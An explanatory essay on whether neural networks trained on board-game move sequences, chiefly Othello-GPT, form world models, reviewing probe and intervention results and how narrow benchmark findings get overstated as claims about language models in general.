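# Benchmark overclaiming about world models: what success on narrow, fully observed tasks does and does not show

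## What a world model is, and how worlds differ

A world model is an internal representation of the process that produces a system's inputs. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers took up the idea, but by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on it. Deep learning then revived it, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts.

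Much of the current debate about world models concerns networks that nobody designed to have one. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) in a sequence. Researchers disagree about whether this training also produces a representation of whatever the sequences describe. This is hard to check with ordinary text, which describes nearly everything, so some researchers turned to board games, where the "world" is small enough to write down. In the best-known case, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves and found information about the board inside it. How far such a result generalizes depends on what one means by a world model and on how much other worlds resemble Othello.

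### What people mean by the term

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, encode the current state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately adopt this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network receives camera images and internally represents the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. This network has a world model even if it cannot work out what would happen if the robot turned left. Good performance without such a representation is not enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game.

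In the strong sense, the representation must also predict how actions and events will change the state. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which forecasts one step ahead, from a simulator, which chains such steps into a forecast good enough to plan with. A simulator's forecasts must stay usable over many steps, change in a sensible direction when the proposed actions change, and obey the laws of the domain. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another, for instance by producing a coherent future that is the same whatever the action.

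Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell (2025) explains it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* using models of the solar system. The lowest is a look-up table of stored answers. A map is better because it shows which planet is closest to the Sun, though not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions but not how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. That question requires a gravitational simulator. The weak sense of "world model" corresponds roughly to the map, and the strong sense starts at the orrery.

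In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, the term has a more technical meaning. It often refers to a separately trained module that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, along with a predictor of the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the narrow definition. In a well-known example from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed each 64-by-64-pixel video frame into 32 numbers and trained a second network to predict how those numbers would change. They showed that a controller could learn inside the predictions and then transfer to the real task. Methods that use such a module are "model-based", while "model-free" methods learn directly which actions bring reward (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls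 a built-in simulator of this kind an explicit world model, and knowledge embedded in learned representations an implicit one.

When designers build an explicit world-model module into a system, the open question is how accurate it is. Othello-GPT has no such module, so it is uncertain whether it contains a world model at all.

The label has also spread to whole products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from a company that builds 3D world generators, counts video generators among the products now sold as world models. Such a system can produce a drone shot of a city that looks flawless from above, but the buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a network called a "world model" does not necessarily contain one in their sense. The reverse case matters more for board games,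 where evidence that a network encodes the current board supports the claim that it has a world model in the weak sense, but neither tests nor refutes the claim that it has one in the strong sense.

### States, actions and observations

Comparing Othello with poker or a city requires a common description. The usual one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into AI from operations research. It describes a world by four ingredients:

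- **States.** A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what can happen next.
- **Actions.** These are the things an agent can do, such as placing a disc or turning left.
- **Transition probabilities.** For each state and action, p(next state | state, action) gives the chance of every possible next state.
- **Observations.** For each state, p(observation | state) gives the chance of each thing the agent might perceive. In the 1998 version this can depend on the last action too.

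(The full definition also includes a reward, which concerns what the agent should aim for and isn't needed here.) "Markov" means that, given the current state and the action, earlier events don't change the odds of what comes next. This requirement helps check whether a description of the state is complete. A photograph of a chessboard is incomplete because whether a player may still castle depends on whether the king or rook has moved before. The state must therefore include castling rights as well as the pieces.

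The agent has no direct access to the state, only to a history of all the observations and actions so far. For a network that reads game transcripts, the history is the list of tokens up to the current point.

### Hidden, random and continuous worlds

A task is fully observed if the inputs so far determine the current state exactly, and partially observed if several states remain possible. Kaelbling and colleagues open with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. Its sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner, and after some wandering it might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Even with a perfect map of the building, it could not determine which floor it was on. Knowing how a world works is different from knowing its current state. The same is true in solitaire, an example in Alex's Notes on a standard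 AI textbook, where a player can know every rule but not which cards lie face down.

A world is deterministic if a state and an action always lead to the same next state, and stochastic if they can lead to different ones. This is independent of what the agent can observe. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University class backgammon as fully observable and stochastic, since both players see the whole board and neither controls the dice. Opponents are a common source of confusion. Nobody can be sure which square an Othello player will choose, but once the player has chosen, the rules settle the result. The choice is the action, so Othello is deterministic. (Course notes from the National University of Singapore have a separate word, "strategic", for worlds that are deterministic except for what other agents do.)

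The same uncertainty can also count as either hidden information or randomness, depending on what the state includes. In poker, each new card is a random event if the state omits the order of the deck, but if the state includes that order, the deal is deterministic and all the uncertainty is about a hidden fact. The player is ignorant of the same cards either way. Textbooks class poker as both partially observable and stochastic.

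Finally, a state is discrete if its parts take separate values that one could list, and continuous if they vary smoothly. An Othello board is discrete because each of its 64 squares is empty, black or white. This allows a finite number of arrangements, at most 3^64 (about 3.4 × 10^30), and a description of the board is either right or wrong. The position of a rolling ball is continuous, so a description of it can only be more or less close.

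| World | State | Do the inputs so far fix the state? | Outcome of an action | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, from the move list | Discs on the board, player to move | Yes | Deterministic | Discrete |
| Chess, from the move list | Pieces, player to move, castling and similar rights | Yes | Deterministic | Discrete |
| Poker, from one player's seat | All hands, shared cards, bets, undealt cards | No, other hands are hidden | Stochastic | Discrete |
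| Street navigation, as turns on a fixed map | Current junction, destination | Yes, given the start and every turn | Deterministic | Discrete |
| Operating system, from a terminal | Files, memory, running programs, permissions | No, output shows only a part | Largely deterministic | Discrete |
| Moving physical object, from video | Position, velocity, mass, friction and so on | Usually not | Nearly deterministic in simple mechanics, noisy in practice | Continuous |

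Each row describes a task, and the same setting can supply more than one. Street navigation resembles Othello only because the map is fixed and the route consists of turns. Driving a taxi through those streets also involves traffic and pedestrians, and the National University of Singapore's *Environment types* classes that job as neither fully observable, nor deterministic, nor discrete. The operating system is also a mixed case. Chu and colleagues describe software as largely deterministic but with many branches created by error codes and permission checks. A command can therefore fail because of a file setting that never appeared on the screen, which looks much like chance to the user.

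### Why Othello counts as fully observed

Othello-GPT never receives the board, only a sequence of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input marks the colour of a disc or shows which squares are neighbours. The board is still not hidden in the way an opponent's cards are, because the moves and the rules of Othello together determine it.

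In Othello, the sequence of moves fully determines the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns, so the game starts with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between two black ones and turns black. The only board compatible with that opening therefore has four black discs and a single white one, on E4. A short program can apply the same reasoning to each later move and compute the board, without guessing, through to the end of the game.

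Some of the confusion comes from a narrower textbook definition. In the National University of Singapore notes, a world is fully observable when the agent's sensors give its complete state at each point in time. By that definition, Othello is fully observable to a person looking at the board but not to a network that receives one move at a time. But Othello-GPT can use all the earlier moves whenever it predicts the next one, so what matters is whether the whole history determines the state.

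### Belief states

When the history does not determine the current state, the best an agent can do is assign a probability to each possible state, given everything it has seen so far. This assignment is called a belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues considered using only the most probable state but rejected this as insufficient in general, because a lost agent should sometimes stop and look for a landmark, and the most probable state alone does not show how uncertain the agent is. A correctly computed belief state contains all the information that the history provides about the present state.

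Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, connect this to next-token prediction. Write z for a possible state of the world. Then

p(next token | history) = Σ_z p(next token | z, history) × p(z | history)

The probability that a given token comes next is the average of its probabilities in each state z the world might be in, weighted by how probable each state is given the history. These weights, p(z | history), are the belief state.

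In Othello, one board has weight 1 and every other board has weight 0. After Black plays C5, White can legally reply C4, C6 or E6. If White picks one of these at random, the probability of C4 is 1/3 × 1, and the other terms in the sum are 0.

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards. A player who looks at her own cards has 50 unaccounted for, so her opponent may hold any of 1,225 two-card hands, all equally likely before the betting begins. If she does not hold the ace of spades, the chance that it will be the first shared card depends on her opponent's hand. It is zero for the 49 hands that include the ace and 1 in 48 for the other 1,176. The weighted average is 1,176/1,225 × 1/48, or exactly 1/50. Betting then shifts the weights, since people tend to raise with stronger hands, but it seldom narrows the possibilities to one hand.

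Kamel and colleagues conclude that a model predicting tokens in such a setting must carry information at least as strong as p(z | history). The equation alone does not show this, because it specifies what a perfect prediction must equal but not how a network computes it. Anyone can get 1/50 by counting the 50 unseen cards, without considering what the opponent holds. Some record of the likely hands helps, however, when predicting the opponent's next bet.

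### Probes, interventions and benchmarks

Researchers can look inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that reads a chosen fact out of the network's activations, such as whether a given Othello square is empty, black or white. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information encoded in its activations. Researchers edit the activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a 2017 experiment on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

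A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems by their outputs. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability its users say it measures. Mitchell describes a language model that did very well in 2019 at judging whether one sentence logically implies another. It relied on surface features, such as how many words the two sentences shared, and its performance dropped sharply on pairs where this didn't work. The model was using a heuristic, a local rule that works in many cases without representing the whole situation. The same doubt applies to the next-token test, which measures the share of a model's top predictions that are valid, such as legal moves in Othello. Its construct validity as a measure of how well the network keeps track of the board is uncertain, because local rules might produce many of the same legal moves.

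## What the board-game experiments measured

The Othello work grew out of an experiment on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer network on the moves of up to 200,000 human games. Their notation writes each move as a starting and an ending square, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. This let them test the network through its ordinary predictions. They entered the first part of a game, added a starting square and checked whether the network's top prediction for the ending square was legal.

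Suppose the starting square is f1, where White has a bishop. If the network predicts g1, it has probably got the piece wrong, because bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2 when a white pawn is there, the error is probably about the pawn.

The test used 1,000 positions, all more than 50 moves into a game. Given the piece that the human player went on to move, the network with the most training data chose a legal ending square 97.7% of the time. Given a piece picked at random from the others that could legally move, it did so 91.9% of the time. Only 4 of the errors in this harder set broke the rules for how that type of piece moves. In 26 cases another piece blocked the path, and in 49 the move left the player's own king in check. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that the network may copy typical ways of avoiding these problems from its training games instead of learning a general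 method.

All of this evidence comes from the network's outputs. To find out what happens inside the network, Li and colleagues used Othello, which has simpler rules.

### Training Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has eight layers. After each one, it represents every move in the list by 512 numbers, the activations that probes read. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) counts 25.3 million parameters (adjustable weights) in a widely used copy, far fewer than in commercial language models.

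Li and colleagues trained the same model design on two datasets. For the "synthetic" version, a program generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. For the "championship" version, they had only about 140,000 games between human players and set aside a fifth of them for validation. Neither version received the rules or any reward for winning.

The researchers then ran the next-token test at every step of games that the network had not seen. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on synthetic games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. For an untrained network, it was illegal 93.29% of the time. The two trained versions learned from different amounts of data and different kinds of games, so these figures can't show which difference mattered more.

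Memorizing the training games cannot explain the network's 0.01% error rate. An Othello game can open in four ways (C5, D6, E3 or F4). Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. However, the boards were less new than the transcripts. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and the four openings are mirror images of one another.

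The next-token test is also lenient because the network has to output only one legal move, and there are often several. It could pass without identifying the others.

### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues looked for the board state in the network's activations by training probes to classify each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. They tried two types. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer between its input and output, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

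A raw error rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing "empty" every time is right for about 53% of tiles. Probes on an untrained network do better, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves are in the list, and a tile stays occupied once someone has played there. A disc's colour is harder to predict than whether a tile is occupied, because a disc can flip many times. The table shows the range of error rates across the eight layers.

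| Network | Linear probe, errors per tile | Nonlinear probe, errors per tile |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Championship | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Synthetic | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The nonlinear probe did best after the seventh layer of the network trained on synthetic games, where its error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a few percentage points better than on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

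*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. This is less likely given that the same type of probe failed on an untrained network. The trained network could still be doing only part of the calculation, with the probe finishing it.

### Editing one tile

To check whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues also ran interventions. Each case went as follows:

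1. They gave Othello-GPT a partial game and used the probe to read a board, B, from its activations.
2. They chose one tile and changed its state, for example turning E6 from white to black. This gave a target board, B′.
3. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read B′ instead of B.
4. They let the network compute its next layer, made the same edit there, and continued to the last layer. Without the repeats, later layers could have drawn on information left over from B.
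5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on B′.

The adjustment in step 3 uses gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights of both the network and the probe stay fixed, and only the activations x change:

x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The loss L measures how far the probe's reading p(x) is from the target board, and α sets the size of each step.

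Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′. They counted each illegal move on this list and each legal move missing from it as an error. On 1,000 "natural" boards, which legal play can reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against B′. On 1,000 "unnatural" boards, which no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. These results are for edits that started at the fourth layer, the best starting point.

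Both lists contain N moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network had the complete list of legal moves in at least 94% of the natural cases, and the figure for the unnatural boards is at least 97%. Memorized games can't explain the result on the unnatural boards, because no game in the training data could have contained them.

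Each case changed one tile and checked the next move. The results are good evidence that the network encodes the board and uses that encoding, which is somewhat more than the weak sense of a world model requires. They don't show whether the network would correctly update the edited board over further moves, which the strong sense requires.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Whether linear probes failed turned out to depend on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the synthetic network using the labels "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs, instead of "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and, unless it flips, "yours" one move later.

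With discs labelled "mine" or "yours", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. The new labels fit the rules better because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between one's own, whichever colour one is playing. A network that predicts legal moves therefore doesn't need to represent black and white as such. Converting "mine" and "yours" back into colours means swapping the labels after every move, which a linear probe can't do because it applies the same weights whoever's turn it is.

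The finding also made interventions much simpler. A linear probe associates each label with a direction in activation space, so Nanda and colleagues could change a tile by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. Over 1,000 cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

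Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and got almost the same probe scores, with 99.5% for "mine" and "yours" and about 75% for the colours. They also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from a network of that depth. However, editing this information did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. This is partly to be expected, because a one-layer network has no later layers to work out new moves after the edit. Still, it shows that a network can score fairly high on the next-token test and contain a readable board that has no demonstrated role in its predictions.

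A recent retest supports the "mine" and "yours" result more strongly than Li and colleagues' original result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe scores with a baseline that records where each disc was first placed and ignores every flip. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89.2%, well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues had reported.

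### Chess, checkers and seven language models

Nanda and colleagues' method worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, which raised the possibility that such representations form only when a network learns from huge numbers of random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger of the two Othello archives. The networks had 25 and 50 million parameters and read each game one character at a time, so they also had to learn how moves are written.

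The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six types of piece on either side). They were right 99.1% of the time on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. To test whether the networks used this information, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Over 5,000 positions, 90.4% of the smaller network's moves and 92.0% of the larger one's were then legal on the board without the piece, compared with about 41% when he left the activations alone.

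The edits were less clean than in Othello. Deleting one pawn also made the probe's reading of other pawns less distinct, and about one move in ten was still illegal on the new board. Unlike the Othello experiments, Karvonen's also tested how well the networks played. The larger one scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting, which he rates at roughly 1300. Probes also distinguished games between weak players from games between strong ones about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% on untrained networks. This suggests that the networks had learned information about the players as well as the board.

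The evidence from checkers is much weaker. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) used networks of up to 25 million parameters and probed the 32 squares where pieces can stand. Their best probe was right for about 87% of squares, compared with 76% for a network with random weights. It classified squares only as "mine", "yours" or empty, so it could not distinguish kings from ordinary pieces, which move differently. They also ran no interventions.

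The experiments' most informative result may be that the probe score did not show whether a network could play by the rules. A network trained on 22,607 human games produced almost entirely legal play. One trained on 16 million random games produced very little legal play, yet the probe read the board from it just as well.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the Othello results depend on one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello moves (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5), some with billions of parameters. They started each model both from random weights and from weights pretrained on text. With the full synthetic data, every version had an error rate below 0.1%. Pretraining on text brought no consistent benefit and often raised the error rate when Othello data was scarce.

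When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. At the one-move error rates, a model that predicted one move, added it to the list and predicted again should fail only about 0.2% of the time, so the two tests probably differ in more than the number of moves.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's, rather than training probes to read the board, and found similarities of up to 97.2%. But two models can resemble each other without either representing the board, since both read the same moves and could share the same shortcuts. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, on synthetic games, their top predictions were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. The seven-model study is therefore good evidence that many architectures can learn to make legal Othello moves, but weaker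 evidence about what they represent internally.

Recent papers build on these designs. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains eight-layer networks on several variants of Othello, including mixtures of them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) offers 10 million chess games as a benchmark for tracking the board exactly.

### How to read a per-tile score

A probe that is right 98.3% of the time sounds as if it recovers almost every board. But the score is an average over tiles, and an Othello board has 64 of them. An error rate of 1.7% works out at

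64 × 0.017 ≈ 1.1

wrong tiles per board. If errors on different tiles were independent, the chance of getting the whole board right would be

0.983^64 ≈ 0.33

or one board in three.

Independence between tile errors is only a convenient assumption. One move can flip a whole line of discs, so a probe that misses the flip may get several neighbouring tiles wrong together. If errors cluster this way, more than a third of boards could be entirely correct. In principle, an average of 1.1 wrong tiles per board is compatible with any share of perfect boards from 0% to 98.3%, so the only way to find the share is to count perfect boards directly.

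The same calculation makes small differences between high scores look larger. At 99.6% accuracy, the best "mine" and "yours" result, about one tile is wrong in every four boards, and about 77% of boards would be entirely right if errors were independent. At 87% accuracy on the 32 squares of a checkers board, about four squares per board are wrong, and around 1% of boards would be entirely right under the same assumption.

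One wrong tile often won't matter for predicting a single legal move, but it can matter a good deal for listing all of them. In the interventions, changing a single tile produced an average of 2.68 errors in the unedited predictions.

Nanda and colleagues did check whole boards, looking in each position for the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 tiles correctly. The share of positions with no such layer grew towards the end of the game. From about move 30, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler routes to legal moves late in the game, when few empty tiles remain and most of those are playable. Interventions on these later positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board as well.

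### The limits of the evidence

The researchers stated many of the limits themselves. Li and colleagues left open "how our results generalize to models trained on natural language". Kenneth Li explained the difficulty in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* In Othello, the experimenters already knew the rules and the form of the board, so they knew what to train their probes to find. The board is also a "sufficient statistic", meaning it contains everything in the list of moves that bears on which move can come next. For real language models, he wrote, researchers "only know a small fraction of the world model".

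Li's essay compares Othello-GPT to a crow that listens at a window, learns to call out legal moves and keeps a copy of the board in birdseed. The crow may still be missing a lot, including "what makes a good move". Li added, "We make no comment on whether the crow 'understands' what it hears".

The later studies contain similar warnings. Karvonen wrote that chess "does not capture the complexity and ambiguity present in less structured environments", and Joshi and colleagues said that their probe scores gave only "a weak signal". The table lists what the experiments did and did not cover.

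| Aspect | What the experiments tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| World | Usually one board game per network | Worlds other than board games |
| Rules | Fixed rules that the researchers knew in advance | Worlds whose rules nobody can fully write down |
| State | A board that the list of moves determines exactly | Hidden, random or continuous states |
| Moves | Mainly whether the next move was legal | Strategy, except in Karvonen's chess games |
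| Probes | Mainly average accuracy per tile or square | How often the whole board was right, except in Nanda and colleagues' layer-by-layer check |
| Interventions | Whether the next move fitted a board with one change | Whether the changed board carried forward correctly through later moves |
| Networks | Small networks trained only on games, and seven language models trained further or from scratch on Othello | General-purpose language models without special training on a game |

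## How a narrow result becomes a general claim

Readers soon took the Othello result as evidence about language models in general, which the experiments had not tested. The scope often changes in a single phrase of an otherwise careful text, so it's only fair to read the rest as well.

### The paper, a letter and a forum post

Li and colleagues begin their abstract with the general question of whether language models memorize surface statistics or rely on internal representations of the process behind the sequences they see. Their answer is much narrower. They report evidence of "an emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state" in one network trained on one game. The subtitle, *Exploring a sequence model trained on a synthetic task*, is narrow too. In the body of the paper they call their finding a "world model", but they specify that in Othello the world "consists of the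 current board position". As a step towards natural language, they suggest looking for a board inside language models whose training text happens to include game transcripts.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, drew a much broader conclusion in his letter to readers *Does AI Understand the World?* He called the Othello work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs [large language models] build world models" and wrote that they "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words".

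The rest of the letter is more guarded. Ng says that whether LLMs understand the world is a philosophical question, because no widely accepted scientific test for understanding exists, and he concludes only that they do "to some extent". He also acknowledges that the study used Othello, but writes that he has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. His reason, separate from the Othello result, is that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages. This is at least evidence about real language models, and it suggests that they represent something the languages share, but it doesn't test whether they keep track of a changing situation or predict what an action will do.

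The letter therefore contains two claims. The stronger is that Othello-GPT demonstrates something about LLMs, and the weaker is that Ng believes it about LLMs, partly for other reasons. The stronger claim is easier to quote, although it describes the evidence less accurately.

The 2023 LessWrong post *Large language models learn to represent the world* also has a title that is broader than its text. The title mentions neither Othello nor the size of the network. The text begins by describing how the researchers trained "a small GPT model", which learned the game "at least to the extent of almost always making legal moves". Its author claims no expertise in studying the insides of networks and is unsure whether the findings justify the term "world model".

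The author also raises an objection and admits to having no answer to it. In most positions, the list of legal moves reveals much of the board. A probe could therefore partly reconstruct the board from any network that can work out the legal moves, and an intervention might only be changing that list. This objection is reasonable early in a game but much weaker near the end. With five empty squares, there are at most 2^5 = 32 possible lists of legal moves, far too few to reveal the colours of 59 discs. A probe that relied on these lists would get many late discs wrong and could hardly average above 99%.

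In a later review of the post, the author called the paper good evidence that networks of this type, "even quite small ones", can build internal models. That is a fair summary of the result and a much weaker claim than the title.

### Four substitutions

Overclaims of this kind usually replace a narrow term in the result with a broader one. Four terms are especially easy to replace: the label for what the researchers found, the system they studied, the domain it learned and the measure they used. One sentence can replace several at once. The broader claim may still be true, but it needs evidence beyond the original result.

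Researchers can decode the board from Othello-GPT, and this becomes "Othello-GPT has a world model", which is accurate in the weak sense of the term. In his letter, Ng goes further. He asks whether the network discovered "an 8x8 board and a specific set of rules", and answers that Li and colleagues "demonstrate convincingly that the answer is yes". But their probes decoded the contents of tiles. Nobody decoded a rule from the network, and the evidence that it learned the rules is indirect, based on the legality of its next moves.

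The two senses are easy to confuse. *General agents contain world models*, a Google DeepMind paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), defines a world model as an approximation of a world's transition probabilities. It distinguishes this from the use of the term for "representations of the environment state alone", and gives the Othello paper as an example of that use. Yet its introduction also cites the Othello paper for "mounting evidence" that agents without a built-in model may learn implicit world models. A reader who applies the paper's definition there will think that Li and colleagues found transition probabilities in Othello-GPT.

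Ng's sentence and the title of the forum post are about LLMs. Othello-GPT shares their basic design, but it isn't large and wasn't trained on language. "LLMs build world models" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that some do, that most do or that they can. Readers tend to take an unqualified plural as a statement about the typical case.

The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard used only partly close this gap, because each was trained on Othello before the test. The study tests what these models can learn from Othello transcripts, and provides little evidence about what they learned from ordinary text.

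Yuan and Søgaard tested the "Othello World Model Hypothesis", the idea that a model trained on Othello moves forms an internal model of that game. The Decoder covered their study under the headline *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*. In the headline, "Othello" describes the experiment instead of the hypothesis, so the hypothesis seems to concern the world at large.

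The Decoder's article says that, if the hypothesis holds, language models can grasp structures "far beyond what their critics typically assume". It also calls the board "fundamentally visual" and concludes that the study challenges the view that systems trained only on text can't solve visual or spatial problems. But computing an Othello board from a list of moves requires no image. The network only has to learn relations among 60 tokens, which is quite different from interpreting a photograph or packing a suitcase. The article does note that the earlier Othello results did not fully generalize to much larger models.

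Yuan and Søgaard write in their abstract that the models "not only learn to play Othello" but also work out the board's layout. "Play" here means producing legal moves. Someone who chose legal moves at random would get a perfect score on this test but lose most games to a competent player.

Ng's letter makes the largest generalization of this kind, from legal moves and a decoded board to understanding. Ng acknowledges that there is no agreed test for understanding, but without one we can't say how much a low error rate on legal moves should count towards it.

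### What encourages the substitutions

The field's vocabulary is partly responsible. "World model" can also mean a learned simulator or a video generator, as Zhu notes, so some readers will expect much more from it than a decodable board. "Grounding" causes similar confusion. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", and The Decoder presents their findings as addressing the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected to things in the world. In the Othello study, though, a token such as C3 relates only to other tokens and to positions on a board that the moves define, not to anything outside the game.

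Shortening a paper's title can remove its stated limits. People usually shorten the Othello paper's title to *Emergent World Representations*, which drops the half that mentions a synthetic task. Coverage can also overstate where a study was published. The Decoder describes Yuan and Søgaard's study as published at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, but it appeared at one of the conference's workshops.

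A claim can lose its qualifier as papers repeat it, even if no one decides to remove it. Richens and colleagues wrote that agents without a built-in model "may in fact learn" implicit world models, and cited the Othello paper. A year later, Cifuentes (2026) extended their work in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and cited the same paper for growing evidence "that they learn implicit world models", without the "may". Neither sentence affects the proofs in these papers. But the Othello paper, which both cite for this claim about agents, studies a network that predicts the next move in a transcript, pursues no goal and receives no reward.

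Narrow results also become general claims partly because researchers across AI tend to treat success on a prominent test as progress towards a general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare this habit to a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. The rooms are an arbitrary assortment, including one for carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

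Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and chose among them partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file formats. The final set had two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. Doing well on all of them showed that a model could generalize across those tasks, but nobody had chosen them to represent language understanding as a whole. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the company nevertheless called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

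Raji and colleagues wrote a position paper about datasets and largely set aside demonstrations in games, so applying their argument to Othello stretches it a little, but the parallel is close. Othello's simplicity makes it useful for controlled experiments but unrepresentative of the world. Raji and colleagues also argue that a benchmark doesn't become general by adding more items. Adding chess and checkers to Othello gives three fully observed, deterministic games, which together still provide little evidence about poker or traffic. A collection that deliberately varied observability and determinism would support a broader claim, and it would follow their advice to develop test items systematically.

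People also make this mistake because they judge networks as they would judge people. A person who can follow an Othello game from a spoken list of moves can usually also explain the rules, set up the board and adapt to a bigger one. The GLUE paper relied on a similar idea, that someone who knows a language can use it in any task involving that language. These abilities tend to come together in people, but researchers need to test whether they do in a trained network.

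### One example can refute "impossible"

Some broad readings of the Othello result are better than these, and the simplest is that it is an existence proof. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can never represent the process behind the tokens, whatever its size or data. The probes and interventions make Othello-GPT a good counterexample.

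Neel Nanda, who led the "mine" and "yours" study, considers Othello-GPT clear evidence that such training can produce a world model. He thinks this happens to some degree in practice, but treats the extent as a separate question.

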